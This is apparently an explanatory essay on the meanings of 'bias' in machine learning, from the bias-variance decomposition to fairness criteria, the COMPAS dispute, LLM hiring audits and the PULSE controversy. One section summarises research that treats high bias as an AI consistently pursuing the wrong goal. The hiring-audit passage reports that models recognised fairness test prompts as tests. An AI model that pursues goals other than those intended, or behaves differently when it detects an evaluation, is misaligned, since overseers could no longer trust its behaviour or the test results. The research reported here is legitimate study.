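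On a problem with six classes and sloping boundaries, the results were as follows.

| Method | Average errors | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 2,834 | 1,788 | 1,046 |
| C4.5 restricted to small trees | 4,476 | 4,281 | 195 |
| Vote of 200 C4.5 trees, each trained on a random redraw of the data | 2,648 | 2,067 | 581 |
| Nearest neighbour | 2,074 | 377 | 1,697 |

Restricting C4.5 to small trees strengthened its inductive bias. The trees and their mistakes became more alike across samples. The more flexible nearest-neighbour method made few systematic errors, but its decision boundaries moved with every change in the data.

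Another of their problems shows how much the averaging matters. The true boundary was a diagonal line, which small trees can't represent exactly, so each tree approximated it with a staircase. The trees averaged 821 errors each. But the position of the steps varied with the training set, so the errors mostly cancelled in the majority vote, and only 177 points counted as bias errors. The method's low bias would not have helped a customer judged by just one of those trees.

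Error splits less neatly into bias and variance for classification than for squared error. Under Kong and Dietterich's definition, if 70 per cent of the trees misclassify a point, it adds 0.7 to the average error and 1 to the bias, so its variance is −0.3. Disagreement among the trees helps at such a point because some of them are right by luck. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (Kohavi and Wolpert, 1996) called negative variance a serious flaw and proposed a definition that avoids it. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* later defined bias and variance for any loss function, which gives the usual formula for squared error and one close to Kong and Dietterich's for classification. A classifier's reported bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

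### When an inductive bias causes estimator bias

In an appendix, Turney relates the two technical senses of bias using a model simple enough to solve by hand. A learner must answer a question with 0 or 1. It has one training record, which is wrong with probability *p*, and a built-in guess, which is its inductive bias. If the two agree, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it follows the guess with probability *s* and the record with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* is the strength of the inductive bias.

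Suppose first that the built-in guess is right. The learner then errs only if the record is wrong, which has probability *p*, and the learner follows it, which has probability 1 − *s*. Its chance of error is therefore (1 − *s*)*p*.

If the built-in guess is wrong, there are two cases. With probability *p* the record is also wrong, so it matches the guess and the learner is certain to err. With probability 1 − *p* the record is right, so it differs from the guess and the learner errs with probability *s*. The total probability of error is *p* + (1 − *p*)*s*, which equals (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*.

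Because the answers are 0 or 1, these chances of error are also the size of the estimator bias. With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.8, the estimator bias is 0.02 if the inductive bias is right and 0.82 if it is wrong. A learner with no inductive bias (*s* = 0) would copy the record and have an estimator bias of 0.1 either way.

So a strong inductive bias can nearly eliminate estimator bias if correct, or make it eight times as large if wrong. Turney's formulas imply that if the built-in guess has a probability *w* of being wrong, the average chance of error is (1 − *s*)*p* + *ws*. This is lower than *p* exactly when *w* is lower than *p*, so the learner should rely on its built-in guess only if that guess is less likely to be wrong than the record is.

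Turney's model leaves out the main reason learners need an inductive bias, which is that they have no records for most cases. But it shows why nobody can infer one kind of bias from the other without knowing the truth about the problem. Dietterich and Kong add that even an appropriate inductive bias can produce a high estimator bias if it is too strong, because the learner may keep choosing a poor rule when a good one is available.

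### Does lower bias mean higher variance?

Bias and variance add up to the error, apart from noise. This formula does not imply that reducing one increases the other, although people often describe the two as a trade-off. In Turney's model, a learner with a correct inductive bias of full strength has no estimator bias and no variance. Dietterich and Kong found nearly the same when they tested C4.5 on a problem whose true boundaries were all horizontal or vertical, as C4.5 assumes. It averaged 17 errors out of 22,801, none of them from bias.

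Still, Geman and colleagues had good reason to expect a trade-off between bias and variance as networks grew. A larger network can represent more functions, which should lower its bias, but it can also fit more of the chance patterns in its training data, which should raise its variance. On this view, test error should first fall and then rise as the network grows.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed that the curve often has another part. Once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly, making it larger can reduce the test error again, a pattern they called "double descent". *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) explains the second descent with measurements on image classifiers. Bias fell as the networks grew wider, while variance rose to a peak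 slightly before the networks could fit the training data exactly, and then fell too.

*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) concludes that textbooks need correcting because they often present the formula as evidence for the trade-off. It accepts that the evidence for a trade-off is clear for many methods, such as nearest neighbours, but not for all. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) argues that the old curve and the new one don't really conflict, because they arise in different settings. The decomposition itself has held up well. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) derives both the classical trade-off and double descent from a single exact version of it, for squared error and a simplified model of network training.

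Geman and colleagues were right that a learner needs suitable biases to control its variance, but too pessimistic about where those biases could come from. They judged the networks of 1992 "largely inadequate" for difficult perception problems. Much larger networks later turned out to have useful biases that nobody had designed.

### Averaging over one model's answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this randomness to apply the bias-variance decomposition to AI safety. They asked a fixed model each question at least 30 times in most experiments and averaged over its answers. Bias is high if the model always picks the same wrong option, and variance is high if its answers scatter across the options. Hägele and colleagues take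 high bias to represent an AI that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and high variance to represent one that fails incoherently, as in an industrial accident.

They tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more steps it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger models. On the hardest questions, that share tended to grow with model size, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance and left the bias unchanged.

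These figures are not comparable with those of Geman and colleagues, because they are averages over repeated runs of one model, not over models trained on different samples. Suppose a model picked up an odd mistake by accident in training and now repeats it every time. Hägele and colleagues would count this as bias, but under the older definition it would be variance, since a model trained on a different sample would probably not make the mistake.

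The true value also depends on the setting. For a multiple-choice question it is the correct answer, and for an AI's goals it is whatever its developers intended. Hägele and colleagues therefore split bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the intended one. They worry that as models become more capable, the first gap will shrink and the second will dominate. They did not measure the second gap, and chose tasks for which they thought it was negligible.

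### Sampling bias and two kinds of "biased data"

Averaging over samples does not show whether they come from the right population. Suppose 70 per cent of a bank's customers live in cities and repay at a rate of 0.85, while 30 per cent live in rural areas and repay at 0.65. The overall rate is 0.79. If all of the bank's records come from city branches, the share who repaid will average 0.85, which is 0.06 too high. Ten thousand more city records would make the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but its average would still be 0.06 too high.

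The sampling bias here is the absence of country customers from the records, and the estimator bias is the resulting error of 0.06. Either can occur without the other. If city and country customers repaid at the same rate, the records would be just as unrepresentative, but the estimate would be unbiased. The bank's blended estimate for a small group was biased even with a random sample of that group.

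If the bank had a few country records, it could correct the estimate by giving them more weight. If it had none, it would have to collect some or make an assumption about how country customers behave.

People also call data "biased" when some groups have fewer records than others. *Word of the Week* observes that this sense conflicts with the first, because data that match the population are usually unbalanced. If 90% of a bank's customers belong to a majority that repays at a rate of 0.85, and the rest belong to a minority that repays at 0.60, the overall rate is 0.825. A representative sample of 1,000 customers would have 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority, so it would be unbalanced. Taking 500 from each group would balance the sample but make it unrepresentative, and its plain average would be 0.725, which is 0.10 too low.

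The balanced sample is still better for learning about the minority. The estimate of the minority's repayment rate is typically off by about five percentage points with 100 minority records, and by about two with 500. This is why survey designers and engineers often oversample small groups. The bank can still recover the overall rate by weighting each group's rate by its true share: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825. Anyone who asks the bank for "unbiased data" should say whether they want the groups in proportion or in equal numbers.

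### The bias term

Engineers also use "bias" for the constant that each unit in a neural network adds to its weighted inputs. Geman and colleagues describe it as a way for each unit to learn a threshold. According to *Word of the Week*, the name comes from electronics.

Suppose a unit approves a loan if its total is above zero. It has a weight of 2 for a steady income, a weight of 1 for a clean credit history and a bias term of −2.5. An applicant with both gets 2 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5 and is approved. An applicant with only a steady income gets −0.5, and one with only a clean history gets −1.5, so the unit rejects both.

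This constant is not a departure from any standard, and removing it would not make the unit fairer or more accurate. Without it, the unit could not represent the rule "steady income and clean credit history". To reject applicants with only one of the two, both weights would have to be zero or less, and then an applicant with both would not get a total above zero either. If that rule were correct, deleting the bias term would give the unit an inappropriate inductive bias, and its predictions would be systematically wrong no matter how much data it had.

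## Social bias: unequal errors, unequal outcomes and stereotypes

A learning algorithm or an estimator can be biased about anything, but social bias concerns how groups of people are treated and portrayed. This sense entered computer science largely through *Bias in Computer Systems*, a 1996 article by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) quotes their definition, under which biased systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups of individuals". The discrimination must be both systematic and unfair. A bank's computer that loses applications at random is not biased in this sense, because the losses follow no pattern. A computer that rejects everyone who has defaulted on three loans is not biased either, if that is a fair reason to reject them.

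*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) recounts that Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted people to judge computer systems by their freedom from bias as well as their reliability, accuracy and efficiency. They sorted social bias by its source. Preexisting bias comes from society or from the people who design or commission a system, and it can be unconscious. Technical bias comes from the limits of hardware and software, or from the way programmers turn social concepts into code. Emergent bias appears only when people use the system, often some time after its design is complete. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats their example of a flight-booking system that began to disadvantage international airlines when it was extended to cover them.

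Machine learning blurs these categories. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, treat technical bias as a problem about what a model can learn, and emergent bias as a feedback loop between a system and the world it acts on. An example of such a loop is the bank that never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) argues that the categories are now too coarse. If a program works badly for people who have had little access to technology, the bias is preexisting because the unequal access came first, but also emergent because the designers expected users with different abilities.

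### Accurate records of an unjust world

People often call data "biased" without saying whether they mean that the data are inaccurate or that the world the data describe is unjust. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) separate the two meanings in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*. (This is Shira Mitchell, not the Tom Mitchell who wrote about inductive bias.) They use "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the training data and the world as it is, caused by unrepresentative samples or faulty measurement. They use "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that are recorded in the data, even if the data are accurate.

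One of their examples of faulty measurement is credit records that count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more from informal lenders, so these records can understate how reliably their members repay. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another would repay a loan, but the records suggest only 70 per cent for the second group. Better records would raise that figure to 80 per cent, but they would not close the remaining ten-point gap, which is real. If employer discrimination against the second group caused that gap, a bank that lends on perfectly accurate figures will still pass on its effects by refusing more people from the second group.

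Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about crime. Police records count arrests, so a group that the police watch more closely will look more criminal than it is, which is a statistical bias. They argue that even a perfect measure of crime would reflect societal bias, because crime rates themselves do, including in how the law defines crime. They add that societal bias may have no technical solution.

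Ekstrand and colleagues describe societal bias as a gap between the observable world and the world that would exist if society had eliminated all illegitimate discrimination. They rightly call this ideal world "arguable". To measure societal bias, one needs a view about which discrimination is illegitimate and how people would live without it, rather than the better data needed to measure statistical bias.

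The same records can be statistically unbiased for one purpose but biased for another. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but used their healthcare costs as a proxy. As a result, fewer Black patients received support. The records could have measured costs accurately and still understated how ill Black patients were.

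### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about social bias in an algorithm began in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published "Machine Bias", an article about a program called COMPAS that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit further crimes. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted anything above 4 as "higher risk". They then checked whether the defendants were arrested again over the following two years.

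| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest whom the program rated higher risk. For Black defendants it is 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the program rated low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of higher-risk ratings that proved correct.

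ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated higher-risk. The developer, Northpointe, rejected this, pointing out that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, Equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics ignored the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffended. According to the Crime and Justice Institute, the researchers Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp also analysed the data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race. ProPublica agreed that the ratings were right about 60 per cent of the time for both groups, but replied that the mistakes hurt Black defendants more.

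*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had mishandled a cut-off date, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

### Different standards for "no bias"

Each side defined "unbiased" differently. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out the main definitions. The last column of this table applies them to ProPublica's figures, except for calibration, where it gives Chouldechova's own finding.

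| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | The idea behind it | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | The share who reoffend, among people with the same score | A score should mean the same thing for everyone | Roughly met |
| Predictive parity | The share who reoffend, among people rated higher risk | A rating should mean the same thing for everyone | 63% and 59% |
| Equal false positive rates | The share rated higher risk, among people who do not reoffend | Harmless people should face the same chance of a wrong rating | 45% and 23% |
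| Equal outcomes (also called statistical or demographic parity) | The share rated higher risk, among all members | The burden should fall equally on each group | 59% and 35% |

Calibrated scores can fail to satisfy predictive parity. Suppose that, in every group, 50 per cent of people with a score of 6 reoffend and 80 per cent of people with a score of 9 do. If most of the people rated "higher risk" in one group have a 9, and most of those in the other have a 6, the rating will be correct more often in the first group, although every score is calibrated.

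Mitchell and colleagues observe that different criteria matter to different people. A judge sees the rating but doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, so the judge will want to know how often the rating is right. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

### Why the standards conflict

It would be convenient if a good enough tool could meet all of these standards. Simple arithmetic shows that it usually can't. Take a group of *n* people, of whom a share *p*, called the base rate, will reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of these, so it correctly flags *np*(1 − FNR) people. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, which means that there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend gives Chouldechova's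 formula:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the group with the higher base rate, the tool correctly flags 350 of the 500 people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 233 of the 500 who will not, a false positive rate of 47 per cent. In the other group, it correctly flags 210 of 300 and wrongly flags 140 of 700, a false positive rate of 20 per cent. People who will not reoffend are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though 60 per cent of those flagged in each group will reoffend.

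The tool's makers could make the false positive rates match, but the tool would then miss more future offenders. To lower the 47 per cent false positive rate to 20 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.6, they would have to raise that group's false negative rate from 30 to 70 per cent, so the tool would miss 350 future offenders instead of 150. Chouldechova calculated that COMPAS would also need a false negative rate of about 70 per cent for Black defendants to equalise its false positive rates in this way. Alternatively, a tool could have the same error rates in both groups, say a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent. A flag would then be correct 78 per cent of the time in one group and 60 per cent in the other, so a judge would have to consider the defendant's group to interpret it accurately.

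The formula allows two exceptions, when the base rates are equal or when the PPV is 1, meaning that the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar theorem by Jon Kleinberg and others for scores instead of yes/no flags, in which the second exception requires perfect prediction. They remark that equal base rates and perfect prediction are both utopian, but in very different ways.

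In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest, so COMPAS could not have met both ProPublica's and Northpointe's criteria. Some of the gap in false positive rates was avoidable, however. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for both groups as it had for white defendants, the formula gives a false positive rate of 38 per cent for Black defendants, instead of 45. Chouldechova also found that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.7 times.

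The effect of a false positive depends on how the court uses the rating. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives higher-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. She shows that, among defendants who do not reoffend, the average sentences of Black and white defendants then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the longest and shortest sentences. With ProPublica's figures and a 12-month difference between those sentences, the gap is about two and a half months. If the court instead used the ratings to offer drug counselling or help with finding work, the same gap in false positive rates could benefit Black defendants.

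Equal outcomes also conflict with the other criteria. Mitchell and colleagues report that if base rates differ, a score with equal outcomes cannot be calibrated, and it can have equal error rates only if it is useless for prediction. In *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023) repeat the common objection that requiring equal outcomes can favour unqualified people over qualified ones. They prefer equal error rates, which allow for real differences in qualification.

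This objection assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and that it is fair to hold them against people. Chouldechova warns that the COMPAS data recorded arrests, not crimes. According to the FBI figures she cites, the police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some of the "false positives" probably did reoffend. If the police catch one group more often than another, any comparison based on arrests may be misleading. The standard of equal outcomes does not depend on such records. Mitchell and colleagues explain that people might choose it because they think the measured differences between groups are false, or real but unjust. So a disagreement about which criterion to use is often a disagreement about whether the data have a statistical bias, a societal bias or neither.

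### What language researchers meant by "bias"

Risk scores concern a definite decision, but researchers who study language software have used "bias" for a much wider range of things. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) read 146 papers on bias in language software for *Language (Technology) is Power* and found that many did not explain what was harmful about the behaviour they measured, or to whom. Some papers used "racial bias" for a tendency to associate African American names with unpleasant words, a harm in how a system represents people. Others used it for software that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive, a harm in how a system treats what people write.

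Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers by two kinds of harm. Allocational harms arise when a system distributes things such as jobs or credit unfairly. Representational harms arise when it demeans a group, stereotypes it or ignores its existence. Thirty papers gave allocational harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. About a third dealt with matters such as accuracy, with no apparent moral concern, and 16 per cent gave only a vague motive or none.

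Much of the work concerned word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Lee and colleagues describe the standard test, which scores how much closer a word such as "programmer" is to male words than to female ones, and compares that with the score for a word such as "nurse". If "programmer" has a similarity of 0.5 to male words and 0.3 to female words, its score is 0.2. If "nurse" has similarities of 0.2 and 0.5, its score is −0.3. The difference between the scores, 0.5, measures the stereotype. In one well-known result, an embedding completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

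Many researchers justified such tests by saying that stereotyped embeddings would lead to unfair decisions, for example in software that screens job applications. Blodgett and colleagues objected that these researchers rarely checked whether this happened. The objection was sound, because Lee and colleagues report that later research often found little connection between stereotypes in an embedding and the behaviour of software that uses it. Even so, Blodgett and colleagues argue that demeaning portrayals are harmful in themselves, and that researchers should say so openly instead of relying on imagined effects on hiring.

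### Testing current language models

Language models can make or recommend decisions, so researchers can test them for unequal treatment the way economists test employers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real job advertisements and pairs of invented candidates. The candidates in each pair had identical education and work histories, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

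GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, gave a positive answer 2.12 percentage points more often for white names than for Black names. An earlier field experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points, and these gaps remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. The others showed weaker gaps or none. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

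Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train models to behave well first reversed the old bias and then reduced it. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence about older models comes from only one model. They consider a gap in either direction unfair, because the standard in such a test is equal treatment of identical applications. The test cannot show whether a model meets the other standards. Nobody knows how an invented candidate would have performed in the job, so researchers cannot count false positives. A model that ignored names could still select fewer Black applicants in real use, if discrimination in schools or earlier jobs had left them with weaker applications.

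Results like these also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications one at a time, gave yes/no decisions or ranked four candidates. Names were the only sign of race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by about 0.2 percentage points.

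The models gave tied ranks to every set of applications that differed only in the candidates' names or only in a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, they usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias, so this kind of comparison may reveal little about how they treat real applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on sets of applications that varied in quality, which made the purpose less obvious. In those sets, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race did, and perhaps more.

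A sampling bias in the audit made one of their own checks seem to show a strong social bias in the models. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the two racial groups had received different applications in that part of the experiment. Comparing equivalent applications reduced the estimated effect to 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

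Vohra and Ravikiran caution that their results do not prove any model fair. They used only 12 basic applications in each field, and a name signals race more weakly than a dialect or a photograph does. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues found the consistent preference for white names that GPT-3.5-turbo had shown, but both sets of results are compatible with small biases in current models.

### Fact or verdict?

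Ekstrand and colleagues use "bias" for a measurable departure from a target and "fairness" for the moral judgement, and these disputes show why that distinction is useful in practice. ProPublica and Northpointe could have agreed that COMPAS had gaps of 21 points in false positive rates and 4 points in predictive value, and then argued about which mattered more. Someone can also accept that a model favours Black names by one point before deciding whether this is unfair or reasonably offsets discrimination elsewhere.

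Blodgett and colleagues, by contrast, hold that analysing bias is "an inherently normative process", because it involves deciding that some behaviour is good and some harmful. The choice of what to measure also reflects such a decision. Vohra and Ravikiran found that a candidate's position in a list mattered about as much as race. People audit hiring software for race because of a long history of discrimination, but list position has no similar history. If researchers present their measurements as neutral, readers may not notice that somebody chose which groups and harms to count.

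Choosing a standard is a moral decision, but whether a system meets it can be a matter of fact. Two people who disagree about whether equal false positive rates are the right goal can both count the false positives. The neutral usage therefore works for statistical bias and for each of the criteria that COMPAS met or failed, but not for societal bias, because nobody can say how far the world is from a just one without first saying what justice requires.

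## Arguments that switch from one sense of bias to another

An argument can go wrong if it switches between meanings of "bias", a mistake philosophers call equivocation. Replacing each use of the word with the definition the speaker intends can reveal the switch. For example, someone might argue that "the bank's estimate is biased, bias is unjust, so the bank's estimate is unjust". With the definitions filled in, the first premise is that the estimate is too high on average over repeated samples, and the second is that treating groups unfairly is unjust. The premises no longer share a term, so the conclusion does not follow.

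### The blurred photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020 people on Twitter began trying out PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Many different sharp faces can blur to the same picture, and PULSE searches for one of them among the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate. StyleGAN had learned from photographs on Flickr. Given a blurred but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, PULSE produced a white man's face. VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias* (2020) reports that it also turned Muhammad Ali white and gave Samuel L. Jackson blond hair.

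Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) records the dispute that followed. When an academic tweeted that the picture showed the dangers of bias in AI, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied: "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said PULSE made everyone look white because the training photographs mainly showed white people, and that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, answered that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

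According to *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), which collects the tweets in the online magazine The Gradient, LeCun replied that he had never said systems were biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of "societal bias" in machine learning: the data, the features, the model's architecture, its training objective, and the way people deploy it. He maintained that the data was clearly the cause in the case of PULSE, and said he was not talking about inductive bias. By then, much of the quarrel was about manners, because critics thought LeCun was lecturing an expert on her own subject. He told Gebru he was sorry that his way of communicating had become the focus of the discussion, and soon left Twitter.

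LeCun's first sentence uses "biased" in two senses. It means that a system treats or portrays social groups unequally when its training data overrepresent some of them. This is a claim about cause and effect, so the change of sense is not a fallacy. Gebru's sentence is about harms, which is a wider subject. In a talk that month she complained that many people had learned to want more diverse datasets and had stopped there, ignoring "social and structural problems". A face-recognition program could be equally accurate for everyone and still do harm, depending on who uses it and on whom. Both sentences can therefore be true. They conflict only if LeCun is read as saying "only when", which he denied, although others in the field did believe that systems are biased only when their data are.

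### Was the data to blame?

In *PULSE*, Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) investigated the cause of their program's skew. They report that searching a different range of StyleGAN's faces made no difference, and neither did restarting the search from many random points. Differences in how often the program found a matching face were not the main cause either. It found one for 79.2 per cent of Black people and 90.2 per cent of Latino people in a test set, but the rate for white people was the second lowest, at 83.4 per cent. They concluded that the skew came from StyleGAN, citing a study in which 72.6 per cent of StyleGAN's faces looked white and 10.1 per cent looked Black.

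These results partly support LeCun. But StyleGAN is also a trained model, and models of its kind may not reproduce the full variety of their training data. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made any skew in the photographs worse. It also needs explaining why a generator whose faces are about three-quarters white would make nearly everybody white.

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues found an explanation by testing PULSE on cats and dogs (*Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, 2021). When 80 per cent of the training pictures showed dogs, PULSE turned 80 per cent of cats into dogs and only 2 per cent of dogs into cats. When 80 per cent showed cats, it turned 98 per cent of dogs into cats and 1 per cent of cats into dogs. Changing the majority reversed the errors, so LeCun's prediction about Senegal was sound. But PULSE also exaggerated the imbalance.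 If 20 per cent of the blurred pictures showed cats, as in the first training set, only 5.6 per cent of the sharpened pictures would show cats.

This exaggeration is to be expected from any program that always picks the most probable answer. Suppose 80 per cent of the animals are dogs, and the pictures are so blurred that even the most catlike one is only twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. The probability that this picture shows a dog is then

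0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 2/3.

If "dog" is the best guess even for the most catlike picture, the program will output a dog every time. Jalal and colleagues proposed choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that this picture would become a dog two times in three and a cat one time in three. With the same unbalanced training data, their method made roughly as many errors on cats as on dogs. It is somewhat less accurate, however. On the most catlike picture, choosing at random is right 56 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for always answering "dog".

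During the exchange, LeCun also tweeted that choosing one standard type of model over another would not make a system "intrinsically biased towards people of certain types". If he meant that the choice would not make a system favour one particular group whatever the data, the results with cats and dogs fit his claim, since PULSE favoured whichever animal was more common. But they do not show that design is harmless, because a rule that favours the majority will favour white people wherever they are the majority in the data.

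### Errors that design shifts onto rare groups

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, answered the stronger claim, that a model merely reflects the bias in its data, in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (2021), though the essay does not mention LeCun. It points out that most real datasets have a few common features and a "long tail" of rare ones, and that several routine design choices reduce accuracy mostly on the rare ones. Engineers compress models, for example by deleting weights, so that they run on cheaper hardware. Hooker and others found that compression preserves accuracy on common features but lowers it on rare ones, including some linked to gender and age. Methods that protect privacy by adding noise during training reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English. Networks also learn rare and difficult features late,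 so stopping training early reduces accuracy most on those features.

Compressing a model can sharply raise its error rate for a minority, and this is easy to miss when the minority is small. Suppose a bank tests its model on 950 applicants from a majority and 50 from a minority. Both the full model and a compressed version are wrong about 4 per cent of the majority, but compression raises the error rate for the minority from about 10 to about 30 per cent. The overall error rate rises only from 4.3 to 5.3 per cent. The training data did not change, so the whole increase comes from the compression.

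LeCun's thought experiment changes the data and keeps the program fixed, while the evidence Hooker cites does the reverse. Both changes affect who bears the errors, so asking which one is *the* source of bias makes as little sense as asking whether a field owes its area to its length or its width. Hooker grants that unequal representation in the data underlies the unequal errors in these examples.

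One can still ask whether the data or the algorithm is easier to change. LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the network each category equally often during training. Another researcher replied at the time that this is also a choice about the algorithm. The remedy requires developers to know which categories matter and to have labelled every example accordingly, and Hooker argues that they usually can't do either for large collections of images or text. Comparing a compressed model with the original needs no such labels, because people can inspect the examples on which the two disagree.

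LeCun was right to distinguish inductive bias from social bias, but one can contribute to the other. David Ha of Google argued, in a tweet that Synced quotes, that if researchers measure progress on biased data, those biases will also show up in the inductive biases of their systems. For example, if most test photographs show white faces, researchers will tend to keep designs that suit white faces, and engineers who later retrain those designs on better data will inherit that choice.

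### "Algorithms are mathematics, so they cannot be biased"

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson examines a bolder defence of algorithms, which holds that they are morally neutral because they are mathematics and mathematics is objective. Some of the 72 people whom Aquino, Carter and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* reasoned similarly about medical scans. One developer said that "an image is just an image", and a clinician said that a rib fracture is a rib fracture whatever the patient's race.

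Stinson shows that "algorithm", like "bias", changes meaning in this argument. It can mean a mathematical operation, a set of rules for carrying out a task, or a whole system that people use to make decisions. Nobody thinks the logical operation "exclusive or" is elitist, but people who complain about a biased algorithm usually mean a system in use, which the argument's premise does not cover. Stinson prefers the second sense, which is the usual one in computer science, and asks whether a set of rules can be biased for its task.

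Alphabetical order is a good test because it seems neutral. In the school year 2020–21, school boards in the Toronto area used it to assign pupils to online classes. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait, so pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson calculated from American census data that 6.8 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. In a district with 1,000 Asian and 9,000 white pupils, those rates would give about 68 pupils of each group with such names, so Asian pupils would be a tenth of the district but about half of those waiting.

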